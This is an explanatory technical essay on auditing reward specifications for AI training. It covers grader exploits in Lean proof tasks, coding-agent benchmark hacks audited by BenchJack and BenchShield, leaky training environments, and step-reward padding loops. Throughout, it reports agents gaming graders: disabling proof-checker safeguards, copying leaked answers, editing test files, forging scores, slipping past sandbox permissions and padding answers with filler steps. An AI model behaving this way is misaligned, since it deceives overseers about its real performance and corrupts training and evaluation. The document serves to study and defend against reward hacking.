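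Meituan's researchers wrote a parser that turns the original problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, and compares them. They corrected the reward and resumed training from step 80. They tested the models trained with the old and the corrected reward on 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Corrected reward, step 96 |
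|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and the theorem check | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both of these and the syntax-tree check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

By the new standard, 71 per cent of the proofs that the old grader accepted from the first model were invalid. Unlike in Zhang's experiment, correcting the reward made a large difference, probably because these tricks worked on many theorems, so the model could use them throughout training. The last row may still overstate the share of valid proofs, because the syntax-tree check was also part of the corrected reward and any trick it misses counts as a valid proof.

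Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show why a second, independent check is useful. Graders usually scan Lean proofs for "sorry", a placeholder for unfinished steps. Vamshi and Yang instead checked which axioms each compiled proof depended on. Some proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B passed the scan but still depended on the axiom behind "sorry". With 128 attempts per problem, this audit removed 8 successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search. An axiom audit can still accept a proof about a changed definition, because such a proof may use no forbidden axiom.

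Sampling from the starting model might not have caught Meituan's problem. If 1 in 10,000 of the model's proofs had used one of the tricks, 1,000 samples would have had about a 10 per cent chance of including such a proof. The paper doesn't give the actual rate. Training draws many more samples and reinforces each success, so a rare trick can become common. Reading the grader's code would have been more reliable, because it would have shown that the model could edit definitions the theorem depended on. An auditor could then have edited a definition by hand and submitted the file to see whether the grader accepted it.

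## Coding-agent tasks: tracing every path to the score

A coding agent has far more freedom than Meituan's proof-writing model, which could edit only one file. The agent gets a command line, a copy of a software project and sometimes internet access, and it may take dozens of steps before a program grades its work. Anything it reads or changes before then can affect its score. The reward specification is therefore the whole task package, which includes the instructions, the files, the agent's permissions, the network rules, the grader and the code that collects the score.

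*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that show why reading the grader's code isn't enough. Both come from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean and submitted a file that switched off one of the proof checker's safeguards. In the other, an agent had to group billing records by customer, but it found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task and submitted those. Both runs earned the full score of 1.00, even though the grader ran in a separate environment.

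*One to More, More to One* (2026) distinguishes verifier exploitation, which gets a wrong solution accepted, from solution leakage, which lets the agent copy a correct one. A copied fix may work, but rewarding it teaches the agent to look for existing answers instead of working them out.

Developers use the same kind of package for testing and training, since the score can go to either a leaderboard or a learning algorithm. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers (isolated environments that behave like separate computers), supports both uses. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) uses Harbor's format, and *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training system on the framework. Audits of benchmarks are therefore relevant to training. An exploit in a benchmark misleads people who read the results, but one that an agent uses during training also becomes more common.

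### Scanning for known flaws

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, including poor separation between agent and grader, reference answers the agent can access, and excessive permissions. They turned these classes into a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers and a program called BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to do the checking.

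BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and where the grader handles data the agent controls. It then checks the design against the eight classes, helped by conventional static analysers that find patterns such as a grader executing submitted text. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it to confirm the flaws.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but a second scan found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of scanning and patching brought the share below 10 per cent. The benchmarks that stayed exploitable had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which patching individual flaws can't fix.

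### Seven requirements for a valid score

A catalogue of known flaws covers only what has gone wrong before. Zheng and colleagues instead follow a run from start to finish and ask which boundaries must hold for its score to be valid. They identify seven requirements, which they call integrity dimensions.

| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never sees protected material, such as hidden tests |
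| Authority | The agent never controls anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader |
| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the grader's own output |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as success |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't reveal protected material or affect later runs |
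| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means that the agent did the intended task |

Software can check all of these requirements except semantic adequacy, which depends on what the designer wanted. One exploit can break several of them. For example, the Lean run broke authority and handoff, and its result also failed semantic adequacy because the accepted file proved nothing.

### A finite model of a run

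Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six requirements in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. Their model divides a run into six phases: setup, the agent's turn, handoff, grading, score collection, and the release of logs and feedback. Each state records the current phase and the facts that matter for the requirements, such as which protected files the agent has seen and where the score came from. The model leaves out individual commands and network packets, which keeps it small enough to search completely.

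Events move the model from one state to the next. For example, Expose(r, a) means that resource r becomes visible to actor a, and Mutate(r, a) means that a changes or controls r. If r is a hidden test and a is the agent, either event leads to a bad state.

TLC, a model checker for TLA+, then searches the reachable states for three things:

1. In a safe configuration, no run may reach a bad state.
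2. At least one honest run must still be possible.
3. In an unsafe configuration, TLC should find a run that reaches a bad state and return its steps.

The second check is needed because a configuration that never let the agent submit anything would pass the first vacuously, like the robot that unplugs its call button.

The results apply to the model, not to the software that runs the tasks. If the hidden tests are unreadable in the model but someone sets the wrong file permissions, the agent can still read them. The sequence of phases is also fixed, so tasks with a different structure, such as a negotiation over many turns, may need a new model. BenchShield treats several agents in a task as one unless the designer specifies what each may see and control.

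### Tracing influence through a package

BenchShield applies the model to a task by building a graph of the package's files, programs and services, with arrows showing what each can do to the others. A configuration file, called the task binding, records who owns each item and which files the agent may submit. BenchShield derives most of this information from the package and leaves only questions of meaning to the task's designer.

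It then traces four kinds of influence through the graph: control by the agent, protected information, failures, and state left over from earlier runs. Each starts as a label on one item and spreads along the arrows. If a label reaches a place where the model forbids it, BenchShield reports an exposed path. Security researchers call this method taint analysis. On the Lean task, it works like this:

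1. The agent can edit the proof's source files, so they get the label "agent control".
2. The source files are the declared submission, so they may pass to the grader. They keep the label because they can contain executable content.
3. The grader rebuilds the project from these files, so the label reaches the settings of the proof checker, which only the grader should control.

BenchShield reports a problem with authority and handoff but not with reward provenance, because the score still comes from the grader. The designer therefore needs to restrict what a submission may contain; making the grader's files read-only wouldn't help.

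The graph also records phases, which prevents some false alarms. For instance, *sudo L7* copies its grading rubric into the agent's container only after the agent's turn ends. A graph without phases would show the agent and the rubric in the same container, which would look like a leak.

Some facts are hard to extract automatically, such as whether a setup file contains the answer. Language models read the package and add these facts to the graph as labels and arrows. They can't remove any labels or arrows, so a wrong annotation may cause a false alarm but can't hide a path that BenchShield has already found. A missing annotation can still leave a path undetected, so the method isn't strictly sound.

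### Testing the audit on 456 runs

To test BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three people independently reviewed each run, and they found reward hacking in 314 (69 per cent). The sample is selective and includes exploits that someone deliberately elicited, so this figure doesn't estimate how common reward hacking is.

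The 314 runs contained 419 separate exploits. Agents usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. Many exploits combined flaws. Commonly, an agent gained control of something that belonged to the grader, then forged a score or caused a failure that counted as a pass.

The researchers then gave BenchShield and BenchJack the task packages but not the records of the runs. Both used the same language model and audited each package five times. An audit recovers a full chain if it reports every requirement that an exploit broke and that can be identified from the package. Recovering the exact channel is harder, because the audit must also name the route the agent used.

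| Benchmark | Program | Full chain, five audits combined | Full chain, average single audit | Exact channel, five audits combined | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 25% | 25% | 27% | $3.34 |
| SkillsBench | BenchShield | 88% | 73% | 67% | $2.15 |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 94% | 56% | $2.04 |
| ClawsBench | BenchShield | 100% | 95% | 78% | $1.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchJack | 23% | 19% | 16% | $5.91 |
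| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchShield | 77% | 66% | 43% | $2.05 |

BenchShield did better on all three benchmarks, but the combined figures require five audits, which together cost about five times the amount in the last column. The gap between combined and single audits also reflects how much the annotations vary from one audit to the next. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield named the exact channel for fewer than half of the broken requirements, so a designer may learn that the agent can influence the grader but not how.

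ClawsBench is the easiest test for BenchJack because its twelve tasks are variants of one environment and nearly all the exploits involve seeing protected material, which the catalogue of known flaws covers well. BenchJack's results fall sharply on the more varied benchmarks.

The comparison somewhat favours BenchShield. The researchers defined success in terms of BenchShield's own seven dimensions and had to translate BenchJack's findings into them. They also switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds and runs exploits. The comparison measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many reported paths were false alarms.

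### Paths that no agent uses

An agent may not take an exposed path. In the billing task, one agent built a working method from the visible records and another copied the leaked answers, yet both received the same score. An exposed path is a good reason to repair the task before training, but judging whether a score is valid after a run requires evidence of what the agent did.

BenchShield can collect that evidence by recording events outside the agent's control. In a test on 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 (96 per cent). Three of the five errors were honest runs that it labelled as hacking. The other two were exploits in which it found the exposed path but no evidence that the agent had used it. It left another 8 of the 60 exploits undecided and certified none of the 60 as clean. In a separate test on 40 runs, a language model given only the task, the agent's actions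 and the result was right 36 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. The full check with BenchShield costs $5 to $10 per run.

Recording runs can also reveal flaws outside the package. On one SkillsBench task, an agent got around its file permissions through the management software of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran. The grader rejected the result, so the agent received no reward. An audit of the package couldn't have found this route because the software appears in none of the task's files. Every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has the same flaw.

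### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues also asked how much separating the agent from the grader achieves without an audit. For each of six standard mechanisms, they disabled the corresponding flaws in the TLA+ model and checked which requirements then held. They also judged which of the 419 recorded exploits each mechanism would have made impossible. A package counts as fixed on a dimension only if the mechanism would have stopped every recorded exploit of that kind.

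| Mechanism, used alone | Exposed packages fixed |
|---|---|
| Grading in a separate environment | 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same effect on observation |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Making task files read-only | About a third on authority |
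| Restricting system calls | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |

A separate grading environment is the best first step, and it needs no language model. The formal model shows less risk than the recorded exploits do, because it treats a submitted file as a single object and can't represent harmful content inside a permitted file.

The low figure for blocking the network may be misleading, because Zheng and colleagues looked at exploits that agents had already carried out, mostly with local files, and didn't test what agents would try once those routes were closed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report removing later versions of the code from the tasks in OpenSWE, a public collection. In one audit of the training that followed, 24 of 66 runs instead fetched the original project or its fix from the internet. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.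 Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports the same pattern in other incidents and concludes that hardening environments reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it.

None of the six mechanisms improved failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result. Isolation doesn't stop a grader from treating a crash as a pass, or its tests from accepting wrong answers.

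Submitting trivial answers is an easy way to find some of these flaws. Zarov and colleagues found 16 environments in which a constant answer, or something similarly simple, earned much of the available score. In one, giving the same answer to every question earned 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 runs ended at exactly that score.

The scoring formula can also reward guessing. In one environment, the task was to write a program that tells valid inputs from invalid ones. The score was p × q, where p is the share of valid inputs classified correctly and q is the same share for invalid inputs. A program that always gives the same answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip scores ½ × ½ = ¼. In a simulation, random guessing scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but honest solution. For such tasks, Zarov and colleagues recommend Youden's J, p + q − 1, which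 is zero for both constant answers and coin flips.

### Flaws in training environments

BenchJack and BenchShield examined benchmarks. Du and colleagues provide figures from training, where they measured several problems before adding defences.

| Problem | Incidence before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
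| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Firewall that the agent can't modify |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |

The first three rates measure behaviour, not rewards earned by cheating, since an agent that reads the history doesn't necessarily copy the fix. The last rate is a share of the inspected tasks. If the grader applies the reference fix itself, every attempt can pass whatever the agent does. Under GRPO, equal rewards give no learning signal, so such a task wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce bad behaviour, as a leak that the agent finds in only some attempts can.

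Du and colleagues also screened their tasks for difficulty. They began with 36,884 candidates, removed those that failed basic checks or that they couldn't run or grade reliably, and kept the 2,699 that a model solved one to three times in four attempts. This removes tasks that always pass, but it wouldn't remove a leaky task that the model solved only when it happened to find the answer, so screening for difficulty can't replace an audit.

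Public training sets have similar flaws. Zarov and colleagues audited 147 environments every one to three days during a training run and made 305 fixes in 114 of the environments' code repositories. In 60 environments, the agent received some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback text. SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests, while SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included later versions of the code that contained the fix. Of the 2,698 coding tasks released with Xiaomi's MiMo models, 519 (19 per cent) still contained the reference solution. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of MiMo environments are leaky but gives no method, and it may be counting a broader type of leak.

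Besides leaks, these sets can have tests that accept wrong patches. Rajan examined 873 patches from SWE-smith's training data that passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A language-model review classed 6.9 per cent of them as wrong.

Influence tracing could in principle find many of the leaks before training, because the version history and the feedback code are part of the package. But Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training, and they report first discovering many types of flaw in the agents' runs rather than in code review. Other developers combine checks on the environment with checks on what the agents do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning the version history and grading in a separate environment, then having a language model examine passing submissions and give zero reward to any it identifies as hacks.

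Stricter checks can also penalize honest work. In 23 environments, Zarov and colleagues had to correct problems such as blocked honest solutions and hidden results. Giving a wrongly blocked solution zero reward also misleads training, because the algorithm treats it as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues therefore advise measuring how often a new check blocks honest runs.

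## Learned rewards for reasoning steps: repetition as a loop and the limits of verifying a network

Tests and proof checkers can grade code and proofs, but no program can decide whether an explanation is clear or advice is sound. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Unlike a formula, the network doesn't show how it produces the score.

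### Scores from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

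Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would fit the choices equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the same data, even with unlimited data. The added constant is harmless if the scores only rank answers, but if a developer used them for single steps and added them up, the constant would determine whether longer answers score higher.

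A model that scores every step can reward the agent many times within an episode, whereas one that scores only complete answers, as a test suite does, leaves no cycle for the agent to repeat.

In mathematics, developers can check final answers, so they often train the scorer on correctness instead of comparisons. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of scorer in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. An outcome reward model estimates how likely a solution is to be right, while a process reward model scores each step. To label the steps automatically, the researchers had a language model write eight continuations from each step and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

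This rule would usually count a filler step as correct, because writing "Step done" after a sound argument doesn't stop a continuation from reaching the right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that labels made from continuations are less accurate for early steps.

### Paid by the step

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The model earned 5 points for a right answer, and in some runs it also received the sum of its step scores, each at most 1. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved when it always chose its most likely next word.

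| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus outcome model's score | 30.6% |
| Plus sum of step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus clipped differences | 31.4% |

Summing the step scores made the model worse than before training. On one question about a number sequence, it wrote five plausible steps that together earned 4.78 points. It then kept adding steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and finished with a return of 146.42.

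Gao and colleagues also reproduced the exploit without training an agent. They padded a correct solution by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence. The summed scores strongly favoured the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, or dividing by the number of steps, still left some padded solutions scoring higher than the original.

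This test needs only the finished scorer and a few solved problems, so an auditor can run it before training. The auditor can also increase the number of copies and record how much reward each new one adds. If every copy adds at least some fixed positive amount, the return is limited only by the maximum length of an answer. If each copy adds half as much as the one before, their total is at most twice the reward for the first.

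Agents that use tools can fall into similar loops. *What Broke & Why* describes a web agent, rewarded for each step, that kept filling in form fields without submitting the form. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Its reward for good steps rose after update 30 while its reward for results fell. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this, but the agent then averaged only 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on results alone.

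Repetition can also inflate rewards from a scorer that compares texts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques to raise its step reward. The developers then instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

One way to close these loops is to reward steps only if the agent completes the task. As *What Broke & Why* points out, an agent that never succeeds then gets no guidance. The rule-based part of the reward in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) can only subtract points. It penalizes the third consecutive run of the same command, commands that do nothing, and steps without any action. An agent can't increase its reward by repeating penalized behavior, although it may find forms of filler that the rules don't cover.

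### Seven ways to combine the same scores

A developer can also keep the scorer but combine its scores differently. Suppose an honest solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares this solution with the same solution followed by 100 filler steps, and with an empty one-step answer, such as a greeting, that the scorer wrongly gives 0.9. The totals exclude the separate reward for a correct answer.

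| Rule | Honest solution | Plus 100 fillers at 0.9 | Plus 100 fillers at 0.2 | Empty answer at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 92.4 | 22.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Each score minus the previous one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Each score minus the next one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum, clipped at 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −60.2 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.72 | −11.3 | −161.7 | −0.11 |
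| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Subtracting the previous score gives the honest solution 0.9 + (0.6 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.9. Each filler step scored at 0.9 then adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The sum telescopes, as it did for the bicycle, so only the last score remains. An agent can therefore still gain by ending on a step that scores well. The shaping theorem is satisfied exactly only if the final potential is zero, so the last score must also be subtracted, which makes every total in that row zero.

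*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) bases its reward on differences in estimated accuracy between steps, because the accuracies are never negative and so can't penalize a useless step. Most steps don't change the estimate, so they get no reward. To give the agent more guidance, the method also gives earlier steps a discounted share of a later change. Rewarding several steps for the same improvement can stop the terms from cancelling, so an auditor should test whether adding steps just before an improvement increases the total reward.

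*SHAPE* (2026) explicitly builds on potential-based shaping, with a discount factor that depends on the length of each stretch of reasoning. If the potential is positive, a stretch that makes no progress receives a small penalty.

Gao and colleagues subtract the next step's score from each step's score and give the last step no score. The total is then the first step's score, however much filler follows. But learning algorithms usually credit a step only with the rewards from that point on. A filler step before the end is therefore credited with its own score plus any reward for a right answer. This looks slightly better than stopping, because the penalty for the filler is subtracted from the previous step's reward.

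Clipping removes that incentive. It subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so filler can never earn a positive reward. This may explain why combining clipping with differences worked best, although the three refined versions differ by only about one percentage point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, which is also never positive. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that multiplying step scores suits reasoning better than adding them, because it favours solutions in which every step is correct, while adding favours solutions with many correct steps. A ten-step solution with one error has more correct steps than a sound five-step solution, but its conclusion may be wrong.

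Averaging step scores doesn't prevent padding, because easy steps dilute a bad one. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40 per cent of its weight to the average step score, and models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. With another method that divided by the number of steps, models wrote single-step solutions instead.

The last column of the table shows why that can happen. Averaging, clipping, logarithms and the minimum all score the empty answer above the honest solution, because the empty answer has no mediocre steps. The reward for a right answer normally outweighs this advantage, but an agent that can't solve the problem has little chance of receiving that reward.

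### Scoring by the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models using the minimum step score as the reward. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model can't increase its reward by repeating steps.

In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average result on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The best model trained on the minimum score reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding right answers alone, and it reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

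Removing the loop didn't make the scorer reliable. Around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads a solution from left to right, so the high scores it gave these openings couldn't reflect the fact that nothing followed. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. An auditor could look for this flaw before training by scoring a list of empty answers, much as one can test for a weak specification with trivial programs.

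The training code also uses an approximation that leaves a small incentive to pad solutions with filler steps. It weights each score r by e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and divides by the sum of the weights, so lower scores get more weight. A solution whose only step scores −0.1 has a total of −0.1. Adding 100 filler steps that score 0.2 each raises the total to 0.15, because together they outweigh the bad step. Padding can never raise the total above the filler's score, so this exploit is much weaker than the one that summing scores allows. Cheng and colleagues don't report an agent using it.

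They do report another failure involving repetition. In a run with doubled step rewards, some long, repetitive answers passed the correctness check, and training collapsed within five updates. The step scorer hadn't seen such patterns in its own training and didn't penalize them.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same idea when training the scorer. It starts from solutions labelled only as right or wrong and blames each wrong one on its weakest step. *VeriGate* (2026) still uses summation. It credits each step with the sum of its own and all later scores, and argues that this smooths out the scorer's errors. Whether extra steps increase the reward under such a method depends on the scores they receive, which the repetition test can measure.

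### Small worlds and endless texts

In a small environment, an auditor can check a network like any other reward. A 9 × 9 grid with four possible moves has 324 combinations of cell and move. The auditor runs the network once on each, writes the outputs in a table, and searches for the cycle with the highest reward, as in the boat race. The table contains every reward the network can output, so the network's complexity doesn't matter.

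Text doesn't allow this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 words or fragments. The graph also has no cycles, because every step makes the text longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. The growing text hides the loop, as the coffee robot's counter does. An auditor could merge texts that differ only in the number of repeated steps if the score didn't depend on that number. The repetition test can support this assumption for the examples tried but can't prove it for all texts.

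### Bounding a network's output

Neural network verification tries to cover every input in a region at once. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), score = h₁ + h₂.

An auditor wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit is at most 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose because it ignores that the two units can't both be positive. The auditor can instead split the region into two cases. When x ≥ y, h₂ is zero, and when x < y, h₁ is zero. The score is at most 1 in either case, which completes the proof.

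Verifiers push bounds through the network layer by layer, and where the result is too loose, they split the region and try again. Better bounds reduce the number of splits, but in the worst case each unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units could require about a million cases.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The network has an input whose output meets certain limits exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no method can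 do.

Practical networks can be easier to verify than the worst case. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, where the networks varied greatly in size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
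| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

The step scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. It is also a transformer, which uses more complicated operations than VGG-16 does. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard operation to make verification easier.

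The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs entered gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An auditor who relies on a proof from such a program therefore has to trust that the program is correct.

The sentence classifiers are the closest of the four to a text reward. Another network first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that takes those numbers as input. The region it checks is a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The box can include points that match no sentence, and it can leave out a rewording that nobody generated. A solution padded with 100 filler steps may lie far outside any box drawn around the original solution.

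*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) computes guaranteed bounds on the total reward that trained controllers earn in small tasks, such as balancing a pole, when their state readings are disturbed. The method needs a trained policy, so it can't be used in a static audit before training.

### No formula for a good answer

Even a verifier that could handle billions of parameters would need a property to prove, and nobody has written one that defines a good answer. Many of the competition's properties require the output to stay within limits or the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly. A similar proof for a reward model would show that small changes to an answer barely change its score, but the score could still be wrong.

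An auditor can state some narrower properties formally, such as "adding another copy of the last step never raises the total reward". This property compares two runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's original specification language couldn't express such comparisons, and they introduced a more expressive version in 2026. The auditor would still have to fix the length of the text and choose a region of inputs.

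Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that a grader should take little compute, be sound and be hard to exploit, and that such graders exist only for domains like formal proofs, program execution and games with fixed rules. They compared a learned scorer with program execution as ways to choose the best of many candidate programs. The scorer chose better programs from 512 candidates than from a few, but with 2,048 the true score of its choices fell to 0.10, compared with 0.83 for choosing by running the programs. An auditor can run this test without training an agent, but needs a trustworthy grader for a sample of tasks.

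The same problem appeared when they trained a model against a fixed learned scorer. The scorer's ratings rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90 per cent. Updating the scorer with real results for a tenth of the data kept that reward six times as high as with the fixed scorer.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task for which a formal definition does exist. A rule-based gate allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites.

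A common substitute rewards an explanation if its cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing more features never lowers that score. If three features matter and the model cites eight, the substitute reward is at its maximum, while the exact reward is about 0.55. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the substitute scored the worse of two explanations higher 21 per cent of the time, and that its errors were mostly overestimates. When they trained a model on the substitute, the substitute score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. In further runs with other models and settings, training on the substitute again did harm, but the amount varied too much to predict.

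Statistical guarantees offer less protection. *VeriBound* (2026) bounds how well a step scorer generalises to new tasks, based on how much those tasks differ from its training data. Even a scorer with a low average error can make rare mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit during training. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that on the test set ProcessBench, trained step scorers did worse on unfamiliar problems than general language models asked to judge the steps.

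### Comparing and simplifying learned rewards

An auditor with a reference reward can measure how much a learned reward differs from it. Comparing their values directly can be misleading, as the two-cell corridor shows. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a network gives the rewards in the middle column.

| Step | Learned reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, into the wall | −1 | 0 |
| A to B | 8 | 0 |
| B to A | −11 | 0 |
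| B through the exit | −15 | 5 |

The learned reward has the same optimal policies as the task reward, because it equals the task reward plus shaping from the potentials Φ(A) = 10, Φ(B) = 20 and zero outside. This holds even though the network seems to penalize leaving and the correlation between the two columns is −0.66.

EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes such shaping before comparing. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

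R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. In the corridor, it is 0 if the network's outputs for impossible steps follow the same pattern. Gleave and colleagues found that the distance predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do.

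However, an average can hide a loop. Suppose two adjusted rewards each assign 1 to about half of 10,000 equally weighted transitions and −1 to the rest, and they differ on only one transition. The distance between them is about 0.01, even if that transition lets the agent stay in place and collect 1 point per step forever.

EPIC also ignores which transitions are possible. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same expected value as 2 and 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call replacing one pair with the other S′-redistribution and show that it does not change any action's value. EPIC can treat these rewards as different, but STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats them as equal because it uses the transition probabilities. STARC also gives upper and lower bounds on the return that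 an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. To use it, an auditor needs an environment model as well as a reference reward.

The auditor can also simplify a learned reward to make it easier to read. In the corridor, the auditor can recover the plain reward of 5 for leaving by searching for the potential that turns the most entries into zeros. Jenner and Gleave proposed this kind of simplification in 2022 and found that it often made rewards much easier to understand. It works best when a person can view the result as a table or a map, which isn't possible for most rewards for text.

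### Cycles in preference data

Before training a reward model, an auditor can check whether the comparisons contradict one another. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives computer-checked proofs about the conditions under which numbers can represent preferences. One condition, transitivity, rules out such cycles. Someone with cyclic preferences who starts with B could pay a little for each swap, from B to A, A to C and C to B, and end up with B again and less money.

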